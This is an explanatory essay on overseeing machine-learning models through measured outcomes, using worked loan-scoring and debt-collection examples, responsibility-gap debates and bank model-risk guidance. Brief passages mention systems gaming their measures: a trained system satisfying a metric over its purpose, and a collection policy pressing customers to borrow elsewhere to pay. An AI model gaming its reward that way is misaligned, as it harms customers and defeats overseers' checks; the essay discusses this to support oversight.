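# Overseeing machine-learning models through performance measures when people no longer write the decision rule

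## How a trained model differs from a written program

Machine learning is a way of making software without anyone writing the rule that turns an input into a decision. People supply data and a numerical goal, and a training algorithm, which people usually do write, adjusts a set of numbers until the outputs score well against that goal. The result is a model, a rule that takes in a case and returns a prediction, a score or an action. Email spam filters and many of the systems that banks use to decide who gets a loan are made this way.

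In the university lecture *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Norvig (2017) explained that a programmer traditionally has an idea and carefully writes down every step, whereas in machine learning a person supplies examples and some instructions for processing them, and the computer produces the program. Norvig's simplest example is a school pupil who measures some points, fits the best straight line through them, and uses the line to estimate a value that nobody measured. The line is already a model, defined by two numbers. The approach is most useful where people can do a task but can't say how they do it. Norvig could recognise friends' faces, for instance, but could not have written down the steps.

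### A loan rule written by hand

Suppose a bank's first rule for loan applications is one line long: refuse if the applicant's debt exceeds 40% of yearly income. Someone who earns £30,000 and owes £13,500 is at 45%, so the bank refuses. Someone with the same income who owes £10,500 is at 35% and gets the loan.

A reviewer can check this rule by reading it. The reviewer can see the 40% limit, ask whoever chose it for a reason, and confirm that missed payments play no part. If the bank lowers the limit to 35%, the reviewer knows before anyone runs the program that applicants above 35% and up to 40% will get a different answer.

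Such rules are crude, and patching them gets difficult. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives the example of a rule that calls a film review positive if the word "love" appears without "don't" before it. Rules like this break as the data change, and in many tasks the clues interact in too many ways for people to list. A bank has the same problem, because debt of 45% may be harmless for a borrower who has never missed a payment, while 35% may be too much for one who missed three last year.

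European law makes roughly the same distinction. *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act does not count software as AI if it runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". But the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count some expert systems as AI even though human experts supplied the knowledge in them, and exclude some very simple statistical predictors even though their answers come from data. For a reviewer, the important difference is whether a person or an optimisation process determined the content of the rule.

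### Supervised learning

The bank's second rule comes from its records. In supervised learning, the training algorithm works from labelled examples, which are past cases paired with the right answer. Here each example is an old loan. The inputs are what the bank knew when it lent the money, and the label is 1 if the borrower later defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bank uses only two inputs, debt as a share of income (x₁) and the number of payments missed in the past year (x₂). The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

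z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It then squeezes the total into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

People chose the shape of the formula, but training determines the values of the two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the constant, b. These three numbers are the model's parameters. This kind of model, called logistic regression, is about the simplest in wide use. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a neural network resembles many logistic regression models stacked on top of one another.

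Training also needs a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction was. If p is the predicted probability of default, the usual loss here is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way. A prediction of 0.01 for someone who then defaults gives a loss of 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain prediction.

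All three parameters start at zero, which makes every prediction 0.5. The first example is borrower A, who had debt of 50% of income and two missed payments, and who defaulted. The prediction was 0.5 and the truth was 1. For this model and this loss, the rule for correcting a weight is short: subtract a small step size × (prediction − truth) × that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on debt becomes

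0 − 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.025

and the weight on missed payments becomes

0 − 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = 0.1

The constant, which has no input of its own, moves to 0.05. If the bank scored borrower A again now, the predicted risk would be 0.565 and the loss would be 0.57, down from 0.69. The next borrower, B, had debt of 30% and no missed payments, and repaid.

| | Start | After A (defaulted) | After B (repaid) |
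|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on debt share | 0 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Weight on missed payments | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.050 | −0.001 |
| Predicted risk for A | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.551 |
| Predicted risk for B | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.500 |

The second correction undid a little of the first, lowering the prediction for A from 0.565 to 0.551. The weight on missed payments did not change, because B had none and the correction to each weight is multiplied by that weight's input. The training algorithm repeats this step over thousands of loans, usually going through the whole set many times, until the average loss stops falling.

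Suppose training ends with the parameters at 4 for the debt share, 0.9 for each missed payment and −3.5 for the constant. An applicant with debt of 45% and a clean record gets a predicted risk of about 15%. An applicant with debt of 35% and three missed payments gets about 65%. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, it lends to the first and turns down the second. The hand-written rule would have done the opposite in both cases. People chose the two inputs and the 20% cut-off, among other things, but nobody at the bank decided that a missed payment should count for 0.9.

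For logistic regression, the loss has only one lowest point, so training moves toward the same place wherever it starts. This is not true of neural networks. Their training starts from small random values, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it can get stuck at a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. Two runs on the same loans can therefore produce different sets of numbers.

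### Reinforcement learning

For some decisions, the records don't contain the right answer. Suppose the same bank wants a system that chooses when to contact customers who are late with a payment. Its records show what staff did and what the customer then paid, but not which action would have worked best. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. The system tries actions, receives a score for each result, and shifts towards the actions that score higher.

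In the late-payment system, the situation is what the bank knows about the customer today, for example that a £100 instalment is five days overdue and the customer has never been late before. The possible actions are to wait, send a text message or phone. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as the amount the customer pays in the next two weeks minus the cost of the contact. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each situation.

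Suppose that so far, for customers in this situation, the system's running estimates of the reward are £50 for waiting, £58 for a text and £55 for a call. The policy picks the text. But if it always did, the estimate for calling would never change, however wrong it was, so the designers have the system choose at random one time in ten. On one of those occasions it phones. The customer pays the full £100, the call cost £4, and the reward is £96. The estimate for calling moves a tenth of the way towards that result:

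55 + 0.1 × (96 − 55) = 59.1

Calling now has the highest estimate, so a single payment has changed the policy for this situation from texting to calling. If the next customer the system calls pays nothing, the estimate for calling will drop to about £52.80 and the policy will switch back to texting, because the estimates only become steady after many trials.

A label gives more information than a reward. The label on an old loan gives the correct answer whatever the model predicted. The reward of £96 scores only the phone call that was made and doesn't show what a text would have brought in from the same customer.

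Rewards can also come late. New York State's tax department must file a warrant before it can seize a debtor's assets or take money from wages, and the warrant by itself may bring in nothing. A system that chased immediate money would never file one. The standard remedy is to value an action at its immediate reward plus the reward that the system expects from the situation it leads to. If a warrant costs $20 to file and opens the way to a seizure worth $500 on average, it is worth about $480, and it beats another phone call worth $100. (These dollar figures are only for illustration.)

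New York built such a system. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) describe how the department had been routing cases by hand-made rules such as "business tax cases over $x will go to the field", which they say rested on gut feeling. The replacement, in use from December 2009, took in about 200 facts on each taxpayer's history and used dollars collected as its reward. There were too many possible histories to list each one separately, so the method grouped debtors for whom the same actions had similar effects and worked out which actions to take for each group. Staff still wrote the legal limits in as fixed rules. Collections rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. They usually rose by 2 to 4% a year, so not all of the increase can be credited to the system.

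"Trial and error" can use existing data instead of experiments on live customers. New York's method worked from data that the collections process had generated. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More?*, likewise used a detailed dataset from microloan collection, where collectors usually follow a strict sequence of harsh steps such as telling a borrower's contacts about the debt. They trained one policy to do well on each instalment and another to do well over the whole loan. The first cut the harsh steps by 49% and the second by 60%. The instalment policy avoided harsh steps almost throughout, while the whole-loan policy did very little early on, became tougher later, and generally recovered more money. The borrowers and possible actions were the same, so the difference came from whether the reward covered one instalment or the whole loan. Wang, in *Data-driven Consumer Debt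 Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, studies a problem even closer to the bank's, which is how to choose which debtors to phone each day, with a limited number of calls, to recover the most money in the long run.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their past cases into three sets, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines. The training algorithm uses the training data to set the model's parameters. Developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and to choose the settings that training does not fix, such as the step size of 0.1 above. The test data provide an independent check of the finished model before anyone uses it. With 100,000 old loans, a bank might use 70,000 for training and 15,000 each for validation and testing.

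### What a reviewer finds on opening the model

The three-number loan model is still readable after training. Its weight of 0.9 means that each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5, and a credit officer can judge whether that figure seems reasonable. Large models can't be read this way because of their size and how they combine their numbers, not simply because they were trained.

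Most lenders' systems fall between a written program and a trained model. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that most systems in production still reduce a customer's transactions to hand-made summary figures and feed those to collections of decision trees, an arrangement it calls relatively interpretable. The paper's own model, built at the digital bank Nubank, is a neural network that takes in the transactions directly. It splits each one into coded pieces: whether money came in or went out, which of 21 size bands the amount falls in, the month, the day, the weekday, and fragments of the text description. The network is trained first to predict the next piece in customers' histories and then to predict default, with some of the older summary figures added back in. Nubank uses it for all customers in one of its markets, more than 100 million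 people.

*PRAGMA* (2026) presents a family of models for the financial company Revolut that range from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The larger models did much better on some tasks, including credit scoring. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, the models were trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. A lender that wants better predictions therefore has a reason to choose a model with more parameters.

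In models of this kind, no parameter stands for "debt" or "missed payments". Most parameters multiply the results of earlier multiplications, so each one's effect depends on the others. A reviewer who opened the file might find a parameter with the value −0.0132 but would learn nothing useful from it. Reading a billion parameters at one per second would take almost 32 years.

Finding a fault is harder for the same reason. When an ordinary program goes wrong, Norvig explained, a programmer can look for the module where good data went in and bad data came out, and the bug must be there. A trained model has no such place, because "everything affects everything". Norvig said in the 2017 lecture that many people were working on the problem but had not yet solved it.

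The bank still has every number in the large model and can calculate any applicant's score exactly. But a reviewer can't tell how the model will score applicants with debt of 45% and a clean record just by reading it, as they could with the 40% rule. The practical way to find out is to enter such applicants and look at their scores.

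## What people still decide when the rule is learned

The people who built the bank's loan model didn't set its weights, but they made many other choices that shaped it. They gave up direct authorship of the decision rule. A person has direct authorship of a rule if they fixed its content step by step, as whoever chose the 40% debt limit did.

A rule is readable if a competent reviewer can work out by reading it, without running it, how it will treat a given case. Direct authorship concerns only how the rule was made, so a rule can have either property without the other.

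| Rule | Did people fix its content? | Can a reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% debt limit | Yes | Yes |
| A regression with five fitted coefficients | No | Yes |
| A large, old code base | Yes | Hardly |
| A neural network | No | No |
| A system that keeps learning in use | No | Sometimes, but the reading goes out of date |

Suppose the bank adds three inputs to its loan model: the size of the loan, years in the current job and years at the current address. Training now sets a constant and five coefficients, one for each input. If the coefficient on years in the job came out positive, meaning that more years in the job raised the predicted risk, a credit officer would notice and could question it or object to it, despite not having written it.

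People wrote every line of a thirty-year-old payments system, but if it has several million lines and most of the programmers have left, nobody can tell by reading the code what it will do with an unusual payment. Staff test it instead, so checking a system by its results is not unique to machine learning. Unlike with a learned model, an engineer with enough time can trace a wrong result to particular lines and change them.

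A neural network has no author in this sense and no readable rule. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, pointed out that testers can observe what a network does with their test cases but not what information it lacks. If the bank's model updated itself after every repayment, even a three-number version would be hard to oversee, because the numbers and test results a reviewer read on Monday might be out of date by Friday.

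Matthias describes the loss of authorship as gradual. A C programmer writes every statement. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer no longer controls the order of the steps but can still inspect and correct what is stored. A neural network has only weights instead of facts and rules. In genetic programming, software generates candidate programs, keeps the more successful ones and recombines them, so software produces even the program text.

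### The choices that remain

The two loan applicants in the earlier example will be called Priya and Tom. Priya, with debt of 45% and a clean record, scored 15% and got the loan. Tom, with debt of 35% and three missed payments, scored 65% and did not. Each of the choices below could change these results.

**Data.** Staff choose which inputs the model uses and which loans it learns from. If they leave out missed payments, the model has only debt to go on. As long as more debt goes with more defaults, it must then rank Priya as riskier than Tom, however much it is trained. If staff used only loans made under the 40% rule, the records would include nobody with as much debt as Priya, and the model's prediction for her would extend a pattern from people who owed less.

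**Labels.** People must decide what counts as a default. Suppose that out of 100 past borrowers like Priya, 15 fell 90 days behind and 28 fell at least 30 days behind. A model trained on the 90-day definition will tend to predict a default risk of about 15% for such borrowers. If it is trained on the 30-day definition instead, it will tend to predict about 28%, and the bank will refuse Priya.

**Objective.** Staff who worry more about defaults than about lost business might count each default four times in the loss. If the formula fits the data well, this roughly multiplies the predicted odds of default by four, raising Priya's predicted chance of default from 15% to 42%. The output then no longer estimates how often such borrowers default, and anyone who reads it that way will greatly overestimate the risk.

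**Model type.** Staff choose the type of model, which rules out some patterns before training starts. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its inputs. If the weight on debt is 4, a rise in debt from 35% to 45% multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5, whether borrowers have clean records or three missed payments. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, could treat the extra debt as harmless for the first group and serious for the second.

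People decide when to stop training the model. If they had stopped after the two loans in the worked example, the model would have scored Priya at 50% and Tom at 57%, and the bank would have refused both. The model needs many more loans to separate the two applicants.

**Decision threshold.** Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000 and a default costs it £4,000. Lending breaks even at a default risk of 20%, where the expected gain (0.8 × £1,000) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £4,000). If a default costs £6,000 instead, the break-even risk falls to 1,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 14%, and Priya is now above the threshold even though her score hasn't changed.

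The threshold is the easiest of these choices to check, because staff can use the existing scores to count how many applicants would gain or lose a loan. For the other choices, they generally have to retrain the model and compare the results. People who make these choices strongly influence the rule, but they often can't predict how a choice will affect a particular applicant.

In a similar dispute about science, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that machine learning can push people away from the centre of inquiry, because a model builds internal representations that scientists may be unable to interpret. Ratti (2026) replies in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that those representations are only one part of a system. People still define the problem, prepare the data and decide what good performance means, including whether a false alarm is worse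 than a missed case.

Ratti adds that how much opacity matters depends on the goal. Biologists who want to know how a cancer works get little help from a model they can't interpret. But if they want to sort tumours into types, they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. This seems right, and the bank's goal is mostly like sorting tumours, since it wants to know who will repay. Still, Ratti claims only that scientists have partial control. A network can score well on medical images by picking up non-medical information left in the image files, and scientists have trouble anticipating such shortcuts.

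### Why reinforcement learning leaves people with less

In supervised learning, a reviewer can pick a borrower from the file of old loans and check whether the label is correct. The late-payment system has no such file. Staff chose the possible actions, the reward and how often the system should act at random, but they never specified the right action, such as a phone call, for any customer.

The system also generates its own experience. In the earlier example, one successful phone call, made at random, switched the policy from texting to calling. Had the same call reached somebody who paid nothing, the £4 cost would have made the reward −£4, and the system's £55 estimate for calling would have become

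55 + 0.1 × (−4 − 55) = 49.1

The policy would then have kept texting. From that point the two versions would collect different records, one mostly about calls and the other mostly about texts, even though people had written the same code and chosen the same reward for both. More random trials should gradually bring the versions closer together, but until then they would treat customers differently because of one phone call.

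Learning from old records avoids this second problem. New York's tax system learned this way, and its staff still wrote the legal limits themselves as fixed rules. But even there, nobody had labelled the correct action for each debtor.

The issue now extends beyond debt collection. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers train all major general-purpose AI models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that progress has been most striking where answers are easy to verify. People choose the check that produces the reward, and the model learns during training how to pass it. The check may not capture everything people wanted.

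### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias drew a moral conclusion from the loss of authorship. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. To control a machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict the specific behaviour of certain machines that learn.
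4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who had enough control to be responsible.

The second premise comes from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual sets out what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias claims that a learning machine can cause harm without the operator or the manufacturer being at fault. These cases are called "responsibility gaps".

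Matthias gives the example of a lift system in a tall office building that uses reinforcement learning to cut waiting times and keeps learning because the traffic changes. A week-long conference on the 34th floor, for instance, might make it worth leaving idle lifts there, and the system would have to unlearn this afterwards. If the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the company loses a lot of money because the executive misses a meeting, the manufacturer can point out that the lifts had changed their own parameters since installation. It may be possible to prove that average waits will eventually reach a minimum, but nobody could have predicted that half-hour wait from such a proof. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its creator must allow them.

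The third premise is much stronger for the lifts than for the loan model. Once the bank stops training the loan model, its numbers don't change. Staff can calculate Priya's score before they act on it, and they will get the same answer if they repeat the calculation next month. They can't predict whether she will repay, but they couldn't under the 40% rule either. Matthias accepts that testers can infer how a network behaves once its training is finished. With a system that learns in use, even that indirect check is incomplete, because the system has changed by the time anyone reads the results.

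### Replies to Matthias

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes philosophers ranging from fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral problem has won enough agreement to count as settled.

One reply is that people still control whether to deploy a system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, compares deployment to driving with epilepsy. If a driver who knows about the condition has a seizure and injures a cyclist, most people would hold the driver responsible despite the loss of control, because the driver knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who sends out a self-driving car can't predict a particular crash but knows, or ought to know, that cars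 hit cyclists.

Matthias partly anticipated this reply. In a footnote to the lift example, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the half-hour wait. The disagreement is therefore about whether responsibility for taking a risk carries over to the harm that follows. The epilepsy case is good evidence that it sometimes does. But the case supports this only when people could have foreseen that kind of harm, and even on the chapter's account, a gap may remain when they could not.

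Another reply is that people can often foresee the rate of errors even when they can't foresee any single error. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans to people like Priya, each with a 15% risk of default. It should expect about 150 defaults. If the scores are right and the defaults are independent, the number will fall between about 127 and 173 roughly 95% of the time. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the real range is wider. Still, the bank can set money aside for the losses, or decide they are too high and lend less.

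Matthias rejected this answer in advance. He argues in another footnote that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. That is a fair point about the executive, who wants to know who is to blame for one particular half-hour, but it is less convincing about the people who run the building. Suppose their logs show that one lift call in 10,000 takes more than ten minutes to answer, and the building has 5,000 calls a day. They can expect such a wait about every other day, and they could add a fixed rule that moves any call older than three minutes to the front of the queue. If they know the rate and do nothing, they are partly responsible for the next long wait.

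### The control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, propose to stop speaking of responsibility gaps. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. They argue that this idea contradicts itself, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. They think that people who believe they have found a gap have usually overlooked that the harm was a pure accident, for which nobody deserves blame, or that someone involved earlier, such as a careless engineer, is indirectly to blame.

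The charge of contradiction is probably less damaging to Matthias than it looks. Matthias's main claim, that nobody had enough control to be responsible, doesn't require blame to be fitting. Someone could accept all of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument and describe the lift case as harm without blame. Their positive proposal is more useful than the charge.

On one account, there is a control gap when an agent has less control than it morally should have or, in the case of a machine, should imitate. In practice, the test is the risk to other people. A drunk driver has a control gap because the danger to others is unacceptable, even when there is no crash. A sober, careful driver who crashes because of sun in the eyes does not have one, however terrible the crash. The acceptable level of risk may also be lower for a machine than for a person, since people may forgive human weaknesses that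 a machine need not have.

A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt, and somebody has a duty to close it. For machines, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assign this duty to the people who make the machines possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can, for example, put a person in a position to intervene or build in safety features. In the lift case, an occasional long wait may be acceptable if waits are shorter overall. A lift that stranded hospital patients every day would have a control gap, even if nobody could predict which patient would be next.

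The proposal doesn't set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so a bank would still have to argue about how many wrongly refused applicants are too many. But people can investigate the question it raises without reading the model. Similarly, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that if a hiring system ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to stop it from happening again whether or not anyone deserves punishment. An organisation can therefore correct a model while the argument about blame continues, as long as it has people with the expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed.

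### Training algorithms that machines find or write

So far, people have written at least the training algorithm. The rule that corrected the loan model's weights is short enough to check by hand. In reinforcement learning, too, researchers worked out such rules manually over many years, according to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attempt to automate the process.

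A *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) presented DiscoRL, a machine-discovered rule that beats or competes with the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks. A neural network replaces the hand-written formula. It starts with random values, so its corrections are useless at first. Many learning systems, each in its own environment, use this shared network to update their policies. The discovery process measures how well they perform, works out which changes to the network would have improved their performance, and adjusts it accordingly. After many rounds, researchers can use the network to train new systems.

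The team first ran the process on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. The resulting rule also worked in environments that weren't used to discover it, including some with very different inputs and possible actions. Under DiscoRL, the systems make extra predictions whose meaning nobody defined beforehand. The researchers later found that these predictions identified useful things, such as upcoming large rewards.

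People chose the environments and the measure of success, and they wrote the discovery process. But the rule that turns experience into a policy is now a neural network, like the policy it trains, so a reviewer can no longer read that rule either. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, report that learning such algorithms from data is growing in popularity, though researchers had done very little to compare the methods.

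AI systems also write ordinary code, including code for training other models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model while still passing correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. At Google, AI now writes 75% of new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

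Unlike a neural network, this code is readable to an engineer. Nobody wrote it by hand, but it consists of ordinary statements that a person can follow, question and change. In this respect it is closer to the regression with five coefficients, though much longer.

People still choose most of the goals. In one Anthropic experiment, humans picked the problem, which was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. AI agents designed and ran all the tests. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the study measured, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. METR, an independent research organisation that examined Anthropic's work in autumn 2026, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*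 reports that human researchers still control the process, but that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Reviewing code is becoming the difficult part. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted AI coding agents. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also expects human review to delay development if people can't keep pace with the code Claude produces. A firm in that position has to slow down, rely more on automated review, or accept code that nobody has read.

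## How an organisation can challenge a model it cannot read

A bank that can't read its loan model can still check whether it works by comparing the default risks the model predicted with how often borrowers defaulted. If the predictions are far off, the bank can restrict the model, retrain it or stop using it. This is indirect oversight, which means checking and correcting a model through its measured results without reading or writing its rule.

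Code review can find errors in how a model is trained. An engineer who reads the bank's training code might find that it uses monthly income where it should use yearly income, which makes everyone's debt look twelve times too large relative to their income. But code without bugs can still produce a poor model, because its weights come from the data.

Indirect oversight differs from having a person approve each decision, because errors in predicted risk show up only across a group of cases. Suppose a loan officer sees that Priya has a 15% predicted risk of default and agrees to lend. If she defaults, the officer learns almost nothing about the model, since about 15 in 100 such borrowers are expected to default. But if 240 out of 1,000 borrowers with that score default, the model has underestimated their risk, even though each approval looked sensible.

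Researchers also try to work out what the parameters inside a network do. A bank that could do this reliably would be better off and could combine it with indirect oversight, but the argument for indirect oversight doesn't depend on it.

### The argument in five premises

1. The performance measure captures what the organisation wants.
2. The cases that reviewers test are informative about the cases they haven't tested.
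3. Conditions stay the same, or somebody notices when they change.
4. Training has not shaped the system to satisfy the measure instead of the purpose behind it.
5. Someone has the power to act on a bad result.

If all five are true, an organisation can find a bad model and correct it without reading its rule.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. The bank might count only defaults in the first three months, although most defaults happen in the second year. It might test the model only on people whom the old 40% rule accepted. Interest rates might rise after the test. The late-payment system, which is rewarded for money collected within two weeks, might learn to press customers so hard that they borrow elsewhere to pay. In these four cases the bank may not know that its model is bad. If the fifth premise fails, the bank may keep using a model it knows is bad. For example,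 a reviewer might report that the model is losing money, and the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans, might leave it running.

People can find and correct a bad model, but they may not, and they may need a year of repayment data to do it. Some applicants will get the wrong decision in the meantime.

Measuring outcomes can expose a flaw in a model that people cannot read, but only after those outcomes have occurred. In the speech *Managing Machines*, Proudman (2019), then a Bank of England executive, described a technology company's experimental tool for rating job applicants. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and within a year the company realised that its ratings for technical jobs favoured men. Proudman pointed out that only the outcomes, over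 time, had revealed the flaw, and concluded that firms should keep testing such systems after they go into use.

People found a hidden fault in the tool by looking at its results, but they had to look at the right ones. If the company had measured only how well the ratings matched its past hiring, the tool might have scored very well, because the bias came from that hiring.

Proudman also argued that the fifth premise matters more with machines than with staff, because an employee can refuse or report an unethical instruction, while a machine can't report a problem with its own learning algorithm. More of the burden therefore falls on the board and, potentially, on junior technical staff, who often have the least power to stop a launch.

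### Effective challenge

The fifth premise requires the kind of review that US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) defined it in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

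On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It keeps the term but slightly changes its elements. Reviewers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

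A challenge can fail if the reviewer lacks expertise, the right incentives or standing. A reviewer without expertise may never think of comparing self-employed borrowers with employees. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model may think of the comparison but not make it. A reviewer without standing may make the comparison and write a damning report, but the model can still go live.

The people who use a model can also challenge it, and they often know things its developers don't. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a branch manager with a lending target will complain when the model rejects a good customer but has little reason to complain when it accepts a bad one.

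### What reviewers examine

SR 26-2 covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so it probably doesn't cover the bank's old 40% debt limit. It is much more likely to cover the trained loan model, though someone could argue that a formula with three numbers is not "complex".

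Reviewers have two main ways to judge a model before the bank uses it. They can assess its conceptual soundness by asking whether the design, the assumptions and the choice of data make sense. A reviewer might ask, for example, why the loan model ignores the size of the loan. They can also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by counting how many borrowers with a score of 15% defaulted. The guidance treats both as parts of validation, along with monitoring the model once it is in use.

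Reviewers may be able to judge a model's conceptual soundness without reading its decision rule. In 2011 the agencies wanted developers to explain a model's methods and mathematics in detail and support them with published research where possible. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that examining the theory may be impractical for some models, and that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more useful.

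An interpretability measure estimates how much an input matters to a model's output. A reviewer can calculate a simple one just by running the model. Tom, with three missed payments, has a predicted risk of 65%. If the reviewer changes the three to zero and leaves his debt unchanged, the prediction falls to about 11%, so missed payments account for most of his predicted risk. The reviewer could do the same with a network of a billion parameters, but the result would be less general because the effect of a missed payment may be quite different for another applicant.

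Models bought from other companies are harder to challenge because the vendor may refuse to hand over its code, data or methods. The agencies acknowledge this, but still describe understanding the model's design and development data as sound practice. A bank can't do much of that if the vendor won't cooperate, but it can run its own old loans through the vendor's model and compare the scores with its repayment records. Indirect oversight may therefore be most of the oversight a bank has over bought models.

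### One challenge to the loan model

Suppose the bank wants to replace its three-number model with a neural network that uses applicants' bank transactions. Nobody can read the network. The developers report that it would have made more money than the old model on 15,000 past loans that neither model was trained on, and they want to launch it next month. The bank asks a reviewer who had no part in building the network to challenge it.

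A loan officer mentions that self-employed customers tend to get paid in irregular lumps. This makes the reviewer wonder whether the network overestimates their income after a good month, and so underestimates the risk of lending to them.

Before anyone looks at the results for this group, the reviewer and the bank's credit committee agree on two action limits. An action limit is a value of a performance measure, set in advance, that triggers review, restriction or withdrawal of the model. Here the measure is actual defaults divided by predicted defaults among the applicants the network would accept. If this ratio reaches 1.25 for any group, the developers must investigate. If it reaches 1.5, the bank won't use the network for that group.

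They set the limits first because it is much easier to explain away a bad number after seeing it, especially with a launch date a month off. They apply the limits only to groups with at least 100 predicted defaults. In a group with 20 predicted defaults, chance alone would produce 25 or more actual defaults about one time in seven, even if the predictions were right, and the developers would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

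The reviewer then runs the test. The network predicted 640 defaults among employees and there were 660, a ratio of 1.03. It predicted 180 among the self-employed and there were 360, a ratio of 2. If the predictions were right and the defaults were independent, defaults among the self-employed would rarely exceed about 205.

This shows that the network is wrong about self-employed applicants, but not whether a better model is available, because these applicants might be hard for any model to predict. So the reviewer scores the same 15,000 loans with the old three-number model, again assuming that a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default costs £4,000.

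| | Neural network | Three-number model |
|---|---|---|
| Employees accepted, out of 13,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Defaults among them | 660 | 880 |
| Profit on employees | £7.70 million | £6.60 million |
| Self-employed accepted, out of 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Defaults among them | 360 | 156 |
| Profit on self-employed | −£0.30 million | £0.42 million |
| Total profit | £7.40 million | £7.02 million |

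The network makes more money overall, as the developers said, but it loses money on the self-employed, while a model with three numbers makes a profit on them. The total doesn't show this because there are many more employees than self-employed people.

The ratio of 2 is above the limit of 1.5, so the committee decides to use the network for employees and keep the old model for the self-employed. On these loans, the combination would have earned £8.12 million, more than either model alone. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the reviewer used the same loans to find the problem and to estimate the benefit of fixing it. The bank should check it on newer loans.

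Nobody has found out why the network fails. The loan officer's guess about irregular income may be right, or the cause may be more mundane, such as a badly coded field in the training data. The bank could restrict the network without knowing the cause. The developers will probably need to know more to repair it, and in this respect models that people can read have an advantage.

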